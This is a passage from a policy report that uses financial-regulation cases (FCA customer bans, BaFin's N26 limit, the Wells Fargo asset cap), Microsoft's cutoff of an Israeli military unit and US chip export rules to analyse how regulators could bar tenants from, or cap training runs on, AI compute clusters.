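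CB Payments holds pounds and other ordinary currency for customers who want to buy cryptoassets through other Coinbase companies. It had more time to prepare than Monzo. The FCA proposed the ban on July 31, 2020, and the two sides spent three months negotiating terms that the firm's automated systems could apply. The firm planned to block high-risk customers' transactions by attaching a software flag to their accounts.

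The negotiations contributed to the failure because engineers at another Coinbase company, in the United States, built the flag from an earlier draft of the terms. As a result, four answers that should have marked a customer as high-risk did not. The firm could produce results for only one test, which involved three employees and took place on October 6, more than three weeks before the FCA sent the final text. By December 18, CB Payments had admitted 4,471 high-risk customers. It fixed the known faults and told the FCA in January 2021 that it had implemented the ban in full.

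The flag that CB Payments used to block high-risk customers did not work in Coinbase Pro, a major trading product, or in the new transaction system that Coinbase introduced in June 2022. These two gaps let in 8,183 high-risk customers. Another 1,034 got through when they moved to CB Payments from other Coinbase companies, because nobody assessed whether they needed a flag. The firm discovered all this only after a customer complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service in September 2022. Staff looking into the complaint saw that the customer's account had a flag and should have been blocked.

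Until then, the firm had relied on a dashboard that showed what share of applicants could use its services. The share dropped sharply when the flag went live and then stayed steady, which the firm took as a sign that the flag worked. But a flag that blocked only some of the people it should would produce the same pattern.

Monitoring improved in December 2022, when compliance staff began checking daily whether any flagged customer had made a transaction. The next month, while extending the flag to customers it had missed, the firm found that a pending order worth £11.35 had gone through. It found five similar orders the next day and canceled them before they went through.

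| | Monzo | Starling | CB Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban began | August 5, 2020 | September 17, 2021 | October 30, 2020 |
| Period of the breaches counted | to June 2022 | to September 2024 | to October 2023 |
| High-risk customers admitted | 26,325 accounts | 54,359 accounts, 49,183 customers | 13,416 customers |
| Share of new customers | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated | 0.34% |
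| What exposed most of the breaches | internal review after repeated breaches | internal review after a control failed | a customer's complaint |
| Fine | £21.1 million (including earlier failings) | £29.0 million (including sanctions failings) | £3.5 million |

Coinbase cited the 0.34% in its defense, according to FinTech Futures' *Coinbase's CB Payments unit fined £3.5m by FCA*, and said CB Payments had admitted the customers "unintentionally". The percentage is correct, since CB Payments took on about 3.9 million customers in the period, but it is a poor measure of how well the ban worked. Most applicants were probably never high-risk, so a firm that did no screening might also have reported a small number. The share of high-risk applicants who got in would be more useful, but none of the three notices gives it. To calculate it, a regulator would have to make the firm record the applicants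 it turned away.

### Negligence or evasion

The FCA did not accuse any of the three firms of evading its ban deliberately. In each notice, it classed the breaches as "negligently or inadvertently" committed. The details support this. A firm that wanted to cheat would hardly have needed to send its engineers an outdated draft, and CB Payments earned only £3,143 in fees and interest from the 13,416 customers, or about 23 pence each. (The FCA noted that they may have been worth more to the rest of the Coinbase group.)

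Some customers may have been trying to get around the bans. Those who returned to Starling after the bank had removed them had a reason to hope it would not recognize them. At CB Payments, customers could lower their risk rating and remove the flag by changing information they had given when they joined. The notice does not establish how many did so to get around the ban. The firm corrected its own system, which it would have needed to do whatever the customers intended.

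These cases do not show that firms rarely evade such bans on purpose. The FCA admits that it generally relies on firms to ensure their own compliance, and that breaches are likely to go undetected without robust measures by the firm. All three firms reported their own breaches. A firm that was cheating would not have done so and might never have appeared in a notice. The three firms also settled in return for a 30% discount, so no tribunal tested the FCA's view of their motives.

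A careless firm might have little to lose if the FCA relied only on its revenue-based formula for fines. The formula takes a percentage of the revenue from the business affected, based on how serious the breach was. For CB Payments, 10% of £3,143, increased by a fifth for aggravating factors, came to £377. The FCA added £5 million for deterrence. For Monzo's breaches of the ban, the same method gave £805,250, to which the FCA added £10 million. Before the discount, these breaches accounted for about £10.8 million of Monzo's £30.1 million penalty, or roughly £330 for each account opened in breach.

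The fines also came late. The FCA fined Monzo three years after the end of the period in which it counted breaches. The Starling case took 14 months from opening to outcome, compared with an average of 42 months for cases closed in 2023/24, according to the FCA. Even 14 months is nearly three times as long as the 145 days in which the example cluster of 20,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. A regulator of compute clusters would have to discover the breach while the new tenant was still computing, rather than wait for a penalty to correct the operator's behavior.

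### N26 and a limit by number

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, limited the online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month across all the countries where it operated (BaFin, *N26 Bank GmbH*, 2021). The order became binding on November 6, 2021. Before that, N26 had been adding about 165,000 customers a month, according to Vixio, so the limit cut its growth by about 70%.

N26 could obey the limit without judging anyone's risk, by using its existing checks on applicants and stopping once it had accepted 50,000 in a month. BaFin also appointed a special commissioner at the outset to monitor whether the bank carried out the required measures, whereas the FCA mostly left Monzo to check itself. There appears to be no public record of N26 exceeding the limit. This is some evidence that it complied, but not proof, because BaFin did not publish monthly counts alongside the order.

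The limit also had a different purpose. BaFin blamed N26's rapid growth for the shortcomings in its risk management, and said the limit would free resources for identifying customers and monitoring transactions. A numerical limit suits that purpose well, but it does much less to keep out dangerous customers, because N26 could have filled its monthly quota with people Monzo would have had to refuse. The limit also turned away many people who posed no risk. At its earlier pace, N26 would have added about 5 million customers by the end of May 2024, while the limit allowed about 1.6 million.

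BaFin raised the limit slightly, to 60,000 new customers a month, in December 2023, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Germany's financial regulator, Bafin, lifts growth limitations for N26*, and removed it on June 1, 2024. Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024) reported that the restriction had stalled N26's growth and led it to spend more than €100 million on compliance in two years. BaFin had fined the bank much less, €4.25 million, in June 2021 for late reports of suspicious transactions.

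The improvement did not last, or did not go far enough. In December 2025, BaFin placed N26 under new business restrictions and gave it another monitor. Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) reported that a special audit the year before and a review of the bank's 2024 accounts had found violations of supervisory requirements, with serious deficiencies in risk management and other areas. The limit on new customers had given N26 time and a strong motive to repair its controls, but much of that motive disappeared when the limit was lifted.

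### Applying a ban to a compute cluster

A cluster operator has far fewer large customers than a bank, which should make a ban much easier to carry out. At CB Payments, compliance staff admitted institutional customers by hand, and the firm stopped taking high-risk ones on August 6, 2020, within a week of the FCA's proposal. Ordinary customers joined through automated software, which took three months to change, and most of the breaches the FCA describes happened there. An operator that negotiates each large contract individually could probably stop as quickly as CB Payments did with its institutional customers.

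Many operators also let small customers sign up online, and a regulator could exempt these customers by setting a size threshold. Suppose the ban covered only tenants that rent at least 200 of the example cluster's 20,000 chips. At most 100 such tenants could be on the cluster at once, few enough for a verifier to read every contract. A tenant just below the threshold would need about four years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would have to apply to all accounts under common control, or a large customer could split its order among several small accounts.

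Having few customers also makes each mistake more serious. Monzo could admit one high-risk customer among thousands with little effect on the overall danger. If the operator of the example cluster wrongly admitted a single tenant that rented half the chips, that tenant could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 29 days. CB Payments took nearly two years to discover its largest breach. From the first day, a cluster needs something closer to the daily checks that Starling and CB Payments adopted later.

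The operator's motives would also differ. A tenant large enough to matter could be worth tens of millions of dollars, whereas CB Payments earned pennies from each forbidden customer. The banks may plausibly have breached their bans through carelessness, but an operator that signed a contract of that size during a ban would almost certainly know it was breaking the ban. The verifier should therefore be independent of the operator and in place when the ban begins, as BaFin's commissioner was.

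### Which tenants are new?

The ban must define "new tenant" before any verifier arrives. The definition depends on why the regulator wants the ban, because the same event can be harmless for one purpose and a serious breach for another. If the operator has grown faster than its safety staff, as N26 did, the concern is how much additional work it takes on. If the operator is bad at checking its tenants, as Monzo was, the concern is whether anyone unfamiliar gets access to the chips.

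Monzo's ban applied to "additional" applications from existing customers, so a high-risk customer could not open a second account. The equivalent for a cluster would be to treat any expansion of a tenant's contract above its starting allowance as new business. The regulator would then have to define the allowance. Suppose a tenant uses 1,000 chips but has reserved the right to 8,000. An allowance based on the reservation would let it grow eightfold during the ban, while one based on current use would deny it capacity it may have already paid for.

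A fair compromise would be to honor reservations that were binding before the regulator and the operator began discussing the ban. The cutoff should be that early because negotiations give the operator warning. With the three months' notice that CB Payments had, an operator could sell long reservations on all its spare chips. The wording should also cover contracts that the operator has signed but not yet started to serve, since applications already in progress were among those that Monzo failed to screen.

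The regulator can deal with subsidiaries more easily if it treats all companies under the same ultimate owner as one tenant with one allowance. An existing tenant could then move its work to a new subsidiary, but the group would gain no chips. The rule also limits what an outsider can gain by buying an existing tenant, because the buyer would get only that tenant's allowance. But if the regulator is worried about who uses the chips, a tenant with a new owner should count as a new customer even if the number of chips stays the same. A tenant that moves from another cluster in the operator's own group should also count as a new customer. CB Payments overlooked this route.

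Resellers are the hardest case, because a company might rent 5,000 chips and rent them out to a changing set of clients whom the operator never meets. A regulator concerned about growth can treat the reseller as one existing tenant and ignore its clients, but a regulator concerned about vetting would have to count every sizable new client as a new customer to avoid an obvious gap in the ban. The reseller could report each client above the 200-chip threshold before that client starts work. It may not want the operator to see its client list and take the business, so it might send the names only to the verifier.

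The operator should still be responsible for the reseller's mistakes. When CB Payments relied on another Coinbase company's engineers, the FCA took the position that the firm could outsource the work but remained responsible for obeying the ban. An operator with the same responsibility would have good reason to write the reporting duty into its reseller contract and to cut off a reseller that ignored it.

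The ban also has to define "customer" so that it excludes members of the public who use a tenant's services. If a tenant runs a chatbot on the cluster, thousands of people may start using it every day without renting any chips. Counting them as new customers would force the tenant to turn people away from a service that was already running. A tenant that lets its users train their own models on the cluster is closer to a reseller, and the regulator should treat it as one.

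## Barring named tenants, and work that moves to another provider

An order that names the tenant avoids most arguments about which customers count as new. The operator closes that tenant's access and keeps it closed, while other customers continue to use the cluster. But the barred tenant can try to return under another name or move its work to an operator that the order does not cover. Microsoft faced both problems in 2025, when it cut off some of the services it sold to a military customer and explained in some detail how it had made the decision.

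### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that a unit of the Israel Defense Forces was storing phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The newspaper's sources said the unit had collected the calls through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft forbids customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

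In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled "specified" subscriptions held by Israel's defense ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI services. The decision applied to one unnamed unit within the ministry. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and Smith announced no wider break with the ministry.

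Microsoft reached this decision by reviewing its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, and staff emails and messages, without reading the customer's files. The records contained evidence about how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and about its use of AI services. Smith said this evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting.

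A storage bill shows where a customer keeps its data and how much it keeps, but not that the files are intercepted phone calls. The reviewers needed the Guardian's reporting for that, and Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The business records could corroborate a specific accusation, but they would probably never have prompted one. They were enough for a company enforcing its own terms of service, but a regulator that had to defend an order in court might need more evidence.

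About seven weeks passed between the Guardian's first report and Smith's announcement, and Microsoft told the ministry of its findings some days before it told its employees, so the customer had time to prepare. Unnamed intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, according to an extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper, and the extract does not establish whether the transfer happened.

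If the work did move to another provider, Microsoft still achieved its stated aim of ensuring that nobody used *its* services for mass surveillance. A regulator trying to stop the surveillance would consider the same outcome a failure, because the surveillance would continue on another company's services.

### American rules on foreign tenants

A government can impose rules on more than one provider. The US Commerce Department came closest to a general power to bar named cloud customers in January 2024, when it proposed a customer identification rule for American companies that rent out computing and storage. The companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Under two "special measures", Commerce could also have prohibited or set conditions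 on accounts held by a particular foreign person, or on accounts from a particular foreign jurisdiction, if it found that they were a source of malicious cyber activity.

The first of these measures bars a named tenant. The power to set conditions would have let Commerce do something milder, such as allowing the customer to keep its website but not rent AI chips. The rule appears never to have taken effect, and it would not have covered American customers.

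Congress considered a different approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to computing power that foreigners access over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reported in mid-November that the bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

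The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control bureau, issued an interim rule on remote access without waiting for the bill. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

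BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is twice its peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of them would exceed the threshold. At the speed and utilization of the example cluster's chips, 758 chips perform about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. They would need 38 days for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, a little over a year for 10^25, and more than ten years for 10^26. The threshold therefore allows Chinese companies to rent enough computing power for useful work, but not enough to train the largest models at a single data center.

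The rule is an export control, but part of it works like an operating restriction. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator that already has the chips must get authorization before providing this much computing power to the listed companies. WilmerHale adds that the operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. BIS can also notify a company individually that it needs a license to supply specified items to certain persons, which comes close to an order naming a tenant.

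One weakness of the rule for this purpose is that it does not cover data centers inside the United States, so it would not apply to a Chinese company renting from an American operator in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer.

The other weakness is legal. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports every part of the rule. An operator challenging the rule in court could quote BIS's earlier advice.

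### Chips rented abroad

Before the rule, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips seemed free to rent them abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent had access to Blackwell chips in Japan through a local company, Datasection. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell has cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas.

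These are all press reports rather than official findings, and the rentals were not necessarily violations. BIS now says that an October 2023 rule already required a license to export chips to a third country "for" a Chinese company, including when that company would remotely use more than half of a data center's computing power. National Law Review calls this position retroactive because the 2023 rule did not mention rentals. A company that relied on the earlier advice has a reasonable complaint, however a court might rule.

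The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, are more serious. The Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024 whether the company diverted restricted chips to China. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the official timeline. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Neither department has announced charges, and Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

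Nvidia's list was a private bar on a named customer, and it is unclear whether it worked. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia listed it, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative site RedState. He also asked whether the list covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The departments' joint statement addressed neither point, so his claim remains an allegation. If Nvidia barred only the parent company, the subsidiaries could have kept buying without anyone at Nvidia breaking the bar.

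On November 23, 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, including Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS said there was a significant risk that the companies would pass advanced chips to unauthorized users. This judgment about risk does not establish that any of them did so. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that its listing was an error, according to the Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

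The government barred Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia did. In that time, the example cluster could complete three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that the decision belonged to Commerce. Reuters had reported earlier that the administration was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A regulator may hesitate to bar a tenant for reasons that have little to do with the tenant, even when it has the evidence and the power to act.

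McGuire also says Commerce omitted a provision that would have extended the listing to foreign-made chips, and HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) quotes him as saying that the listing therefore has "ZERO effect". That is probably too strong. The November rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States, a requirement that should cover most of Megaspeed's purchases. But neither measure removes chips the company already has.

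### What a tenant bar requires

An operator ordered to bar a tenant must first find out which of its customers the order covers. Accounts are often in the name of a local subsidiary, so the operator has to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, even through other companies. US rules commonly define a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it.

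The order needs to specify how to calculate indirect ownership. Suppose a barred group owns 60% of company A, and A owns 40% of company B, which rents chips. Multiplying the two shares gives the group 24% of B, just under a 25% limit. But the group controls A, so it can direct how A votes its entire 40%. A regulator concerned about control should therefore count the full 40% and treat B as part of the group.

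A company can also gain influence over another without owning it. The Financial Times reported that Apex lent money to Speedmatrix in 2024 and that Speedmatrix pledged its whole business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. A loan like this does not prove that the lender chose who used the chips, but an operator that checked only a list of shareholders would miss the relationship. The operator should also ask who finances its largest customers, guarantees their debts and pays their bills.

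Customers may refuse to identify their owners. Under the November rule, if a data center will not or cannot provide enough information to verify compliance, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A tenant bar could use the same presumption, so that a large customer would get no chips until it identified its owners. This would hurt some honest customers, such as a company whose investors have a contractual right to anonymity. Those customers could disclose the names to the regulator alone.

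Once the operator has identified the tenant, it must also bar the tenant's affiliates and anyone who rents on the tenant's behalf. A fixed list of affiliates is easy to apply but soon goes out of date, since a group can register a new company in days. A general rule covering every company under common control lasts longer but requires more judgment. The order should include the list, so that the operator has no excuse for missing a known affiliate, and the general rule, so that the tenant gains nothing by creating a new one. The November rule uses a general rule of this kind. BIS wants customer checks to cover indirect ownership and control so that companies cannot escape "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

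A barred tenant could also hire another company to do the computing and hand over the results. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the US rule requires a license when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for a restricted company. An operator cannot learn who will receive the finished model from measurements on the chips. The operator would have to ask the customer for a written declaration, and the verifier would need the right to inspect the customer's contracts if it doubted the declaration.

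The next step is to revoke the tenant's credentials, which takes more than disabling passwords. Cloud customers also create keys and machine identities, which let software start jobs or read data without a person logging in. An intruder who gets in through one of these can create others. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes such a case from the autumn of 2026, in which attackers compromised application identities connected to ConnectWise, a supplier of cloud backups. ConnectWise disabled its own connections but could not determine what had changed in every customer's systems, so the customers had to check for themselves.

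An operator barring a tenant has the same technical problem that ConnectWise had with intruders. The operator should list every identity that can start a job or reach stored data, trace each one to a customer, and disable those that belong to the barred group. The verifier can then watch the operator try the old credentials and confirm that they fail. Jobs already running need a separate check, because they may continue after the person who started them has lost access.

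The regulator must also decide what happens to the tenant's data. Letting the tenant download everything would allow it to take a half-trained model to another operator and resume the run. A complete ban on downloads, however, could destroy payroll or medical records unrelated to the violation. A sensible order would release ordinary records promptly and hold back the saved model from the suspect run until the regulator decided what to do with it. To tell the two apart without reading the files, the operator might need the tenant's help, and the tenant would have little reason to be honest.

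From then on, the operator has to check its billing and access logs for signs that the tenant has returned. Suppose a tenant that used 3,000 chips leaves on Monday, and a newly registered company asks for 3,000 on Thursday. That would justify comparing the two customers' payment details, login addresses and contact people. It wouldn't prove that the tenant has returned, since demand for chips is high and the operator has just freed 3,000 of them. These checks don't require reading customers' content, and they use evidence similar to what Microsoft's reviewers used.

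Exceptions based on what a tenant computes are harder to check. The November rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. An operator can verify a customer's identity from documents, but it would need some form of workload classification to verify this exception. BIS requires companies that use the exception to report it, so inspectors at least have a declaration to check.

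### Why one provider cannot see the whole job

A barred tenant can take its saved model to a competitor, and a tenant subject to a training-run cap can divide a run among several operators from the start. Even an operator that complies fully knows only how many of its own chips the tenant used and for how long, and does not ordinarily know what the tenant rents elsewhere.

The shortcut of clearing every customer whose total computing is below the cap works only if the total includes every provider. If a tenant divides a run of 10^25 FLOP equally among four operators, each sees 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and can truthfully report that the tenant is far below a 10^25 cap.

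Looking more closely at the work may not help either. The four jobs could be parts of one training run or four separate projects, and the traffic between them will normally be encrypted. An operator that has promised not to read its customers' code or data has no simple way to tell which.

BIS anticipated part of this problem. Its threshold applies to "linked data centers" as well as to single ones, and the links can be digital rather than physical. WilmerHale explains that these are separate data centers that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". An operator can apply this test to its own sites fairly easily. But if a tenant connects chips rented from unrelated companies, those companies may not realize that a link exists. The licensing requirement depends on knowledge, so it would be hard to show that any of them had broken it.

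A developer with enough money could also buy chips instead of renting them. Rahman concludes from simulations that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold by spreading its work over sites too small to fall under any proposed registration requirement, though this would cost more than using one large cluster. The largest published run using this approach took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the lowest threshold for a ban, so his conclusions about the highest thresholds depend heavily on extrapolation.

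### Adding up a tenant's computing

The most direct remedy for work divided among cloud providers is to combine their records. Each provider would report its large tenants, under the name of the ultimate owner, to a regulator that adds up each owner's use across providers. The main difficulty is choosing the size at which reporting begins. If it begins at the cap itself, a tenant can avoid being reported by splitting its work between two providers. A lower reporting level catches runs divided among more providers but also reveals many more customers to the regulator.

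The example cluster can deliver about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which limits how many of its tenants could reach any given level of compute.

| Providers sharing a 10^25 FLOP run equally | Reporting level needed to see each share | Most tenants that could reach it on the example cluster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25 FLOP | 25 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 100 |
| 10 | 10^24 FLOP | 252 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,261 |

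Real numbers would be smaller, because a few tenants usually take much of a cluster. Even so, an official could read the files of 25 tenants individually but would need software to handle more than a thousand. Most of those tenants would be doing nothing that concerned the regulator, and many would only be running finished models for their users, which also counts towards the total. A reporting level of around 10^24 seems a reasonable compromise for a cap of 10^25, because a tenant that wanted to exceed the cap without being reported would have to negotiate with more than ten providers and persuade each that it was an ordinary customer.

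The reports would need a common format. If an operator rents chips to a reseller and both report the same hours, those hours will be counted twice. A tenant known by different names at different operators will look like several smaller tenants. Giving each corporate group an official number would solve most of this, though it would require some paperwork when companies merge or are sold.

Tenants have a fair objection to sharing these records. The amount of computing a company buys can reveal when it is preparing a new model, and its choice of provider may also be a trade secret. If operators exchanged the records directly, they would learn about each other's customers and could use the information to set prices or win business. Reporting only to the regulator avoids this, but a single leak would then expose the whole industry's plans.

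A narrower scheme would let operators share information only about tenants they suspect. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act already lets American banks exchange information about suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. A cloud operator that had just barred a tenant could warn other providers in the same way, which would help any that the tenant approached next. This would reveal information about far fewer customers than routine reporting. But it would rarely detect a run divided among providers, because no provider would have a reason to ask about a tenant that looked ordinary to all of them.

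The simplest way to keep an already barred tenant from switching providers is to address the order to every licensed operator. The tenant could then move only to an operator outside the government's reach. An order that covers the whole market is a much harsher penalty than losing one supplier, so a mistake would do more damage. The tenant should therefore be able to appeal quickly, and the order should state what the tenant must do to have the bar lifted.

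### Finding unregistered chips

Combining customer records does not help when the developer owns the chips and has told nobody about them. Rahman considers chip tracking among the most effective of the countermeasures he reviews. Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or retire a chip. Spreading a run over many sites wastes some computing, so it takes more chips in total than using one cluster. The more chips a registry covers, the harder it is to collect enough for such a run unnoticed.

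The registry should add up chips by owner as well as by site. A threshold of 16 chips per site, like the one Scher and colleagues proposed, does not reveal a company that has 16 chips at each of 100 addresses. Totals by owner would show 1,600 chips under one name. To hide them, the company would have to divide them among false owners, which an investigator could look for using the same ownership checks that a tenant bar requires.

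Registering AI chips would be expensive to set up, because the government would need to trace chips that changed hands before the registry existed. Chips also break and get replaced, so some records would always be wrong even if owners reported honestly. A list of who owns AI chips and where they keep them would be valuable to thieves, competitors and foreign intelligence services. Supporters of a right to compute would object to registration in principle, especially for small owners. The government could exempt anyone who owned only a few chips in total, which would be safer than exempting every small site.

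Some governments have begun to collect parts of this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector could compare the two, since a data center that imported thousands of chips but drew little power might have sent them elsewhere.

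The chips could help keep the registry accurate. One proposal would have each chip answer a cryptographic challenge from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the correct answer arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends the challenge, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away, and answers to several servers narrow the area further. The method can reveal that a chip registered in Singapore has left the region, but not which tenant is using it, and it works well only if most chips have the feature. Owners may also dislike equipment that reports its location to a government, although a check this coarse would reveal much less than a precise address.

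Rahman also recommends adding a threshold for chip memory to the registration criteria, which in existing proposals mostly measure speed. A site must hold a model, or its share of one, in that memory while training it. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a threshold based on speed alone can miss sites that can work on large models. With both thresholds, a developer trying to stay unregistered would have to accept smaller models or use many more sites, which would raise its costs and the risk of discovery.

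A memory threshold would also apply to people who don't train models. Storing the parameters of Llama 3.1-405B at two bytes each takes 810 gigabytes, the memory of about eleven H100s, so a hospital or university that only wanted to run that model privately might have to register. Registration would be a small burden if it meant a short form once a year, but a considerable one if every registered site had to admit inspectors. The regulator should therefore base its inspections on the total number of chips an owner has and on any specific suspicion.

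Rahman is much less hopeful about limiting connection speeds and monitoring internet traffic patterns. He expects determined developers to get around both measures, and he thinks restricting ordinary broadband enough to matter would be politically unacceptable. These measures would also intrude on millions of people who own no AI chips.

He has more confidence in whistleblower programs, financial investigations and inspections of suspected sites. Each additional site requires people to rent the space, install the machines and pay the electricity bill, and any of them might talk. A longer run gives them more chances to do so. A tip also gives inspectors a reason to examine one company rather than all of them, which makes this approach easier to reconcile with privacy. The Microsoft case began similarly, when people who knew what was in the files told a newspaper. A regulator could offer such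 people a confidential way to report and protection from dismissal, but it would then have to investigate false reports as well as true ones.

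## Caps on size and output: Wells Fargo and Boeing

A regulator can also limit how much a company does without restricting which customers it serves. The Federal Reserve held the bank Wells Fargo to its 2017 size for more than seven years, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has limited how many 737 MAX jets Boeing builds each month since January 2024. Neither company appears to have exceeded its limit, whereas the three British firms broke their customer bans thousands of times. One likely reason is that a bank's assets and an aircraft maker's output are easier to measure than the risk a customer poses. How easily a verifier can check a cap on training runs depends on which quantity the rule limits.

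### The order against Wells Fargo

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo to stop growing until it had improved its management. The bank had been through a scandal over fake accounts in 2016, and the Fed blamed a strategy that emphasized sales and growth without adequately controlling risk. Wells Fargo consented to the order. The Federal Reserve (2018) required every current director to sign it and announced that the bank would replace four of them that year.

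The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total consolidated assets, meaning everything the parent company and its subsidiaries own, including loans, securities and cash. The limit was the bank's total on December 31, 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Because the limit used a past date, Wells Fargo could not raise it by growing in the weeks before the order.

The Fed tested compliance at the end of each quarter, starting in June 2018. It took the bank's average assets for that quarter and for the one before, and the mean of the two could not exceed the limit:

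(A₁ + A₂) / 2 ≤ $1.95 trillion

A bank that averaged $1.90 trillion in one quarter could therefore average $2.00 trillion in the next, and could alternate between the two indefinitely and pass every test. But it could not pass by shrinking for one day at the end of the quarter, because the test used daily averages, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Wells Fargo & Co. Receives Temporary Limited Relief From Asset Cap Restriction* (2020).

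Both the limit and the averages came from the FR Y-9C, the financial report that large bank holding companies file with the Fed every quarter. Wells Fargo prepared the report itself, so the Fed depended on the bank's accounts, but it did not have to create a new measurement or place staff in the branches. The bank could choose its own business as long as it stayed below the limit. ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Bans Wells Fargo From Growing After Repeat Scandals* (2018) reported that Fed officials said the bank was welcome to keep taking deposits and making loans.

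### How the bank stayed below the limit

Wells Fargo made room for other business partly by cutting its cash holdings, which fell by about a third in the two years to the end of 2019. Staying below the cap became harder in the spring of 2020, when companies frightened by the pandemic borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars on credit lines their banks had already promised them. These loans increased the banks' assets, and Wells Fargo had to sell other assets quickly to stay below the cap, according to people quoted in Fox Business' *Wells Fargo sold assets to stay under Fed asset cap*.

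International Business Times' *Wells Fargo Forced To Unload Numerous Assets During Spring* reported that the bank sold about 10% more receivables (money that customers owe) than usual. The order forbade the bank to "take any action" that would push its average assets over the limit. Wells Fargo sold assets rather than argue that its customers had taken the action by borrowing.

Other banks and investors typically buy assets of this kind. A sale makes the capped bank smaller while the loans continue elsewhere, much as a barred tenant's work can continue with another provider. This was consistent with the Fed's purpose, because the Fed thought Wells Fargo was badly managed and had no objection to the loans. Such sales would be a problem for a regulator that wanted less of an activity overall.

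The Fed made one exception to the cap. On April 3, 2020, the government opened the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered forgivable loans to small businesses through banks. Wells Fargo started taking applications the next day and soon estimated that it would run out of room under the cap, according to Banking Dive. On April 8, the Federal Reserve (2020) stopped counting loans made under this program and a second one it was still preparing. In return, Wells Fargo had to give any benefits from these loans to the Treasury or to approved nonprofit organizations. The exception was easy to police because every application in the first program passed through a government system, and the bank had little reason to stretch an exception it could not profit from.

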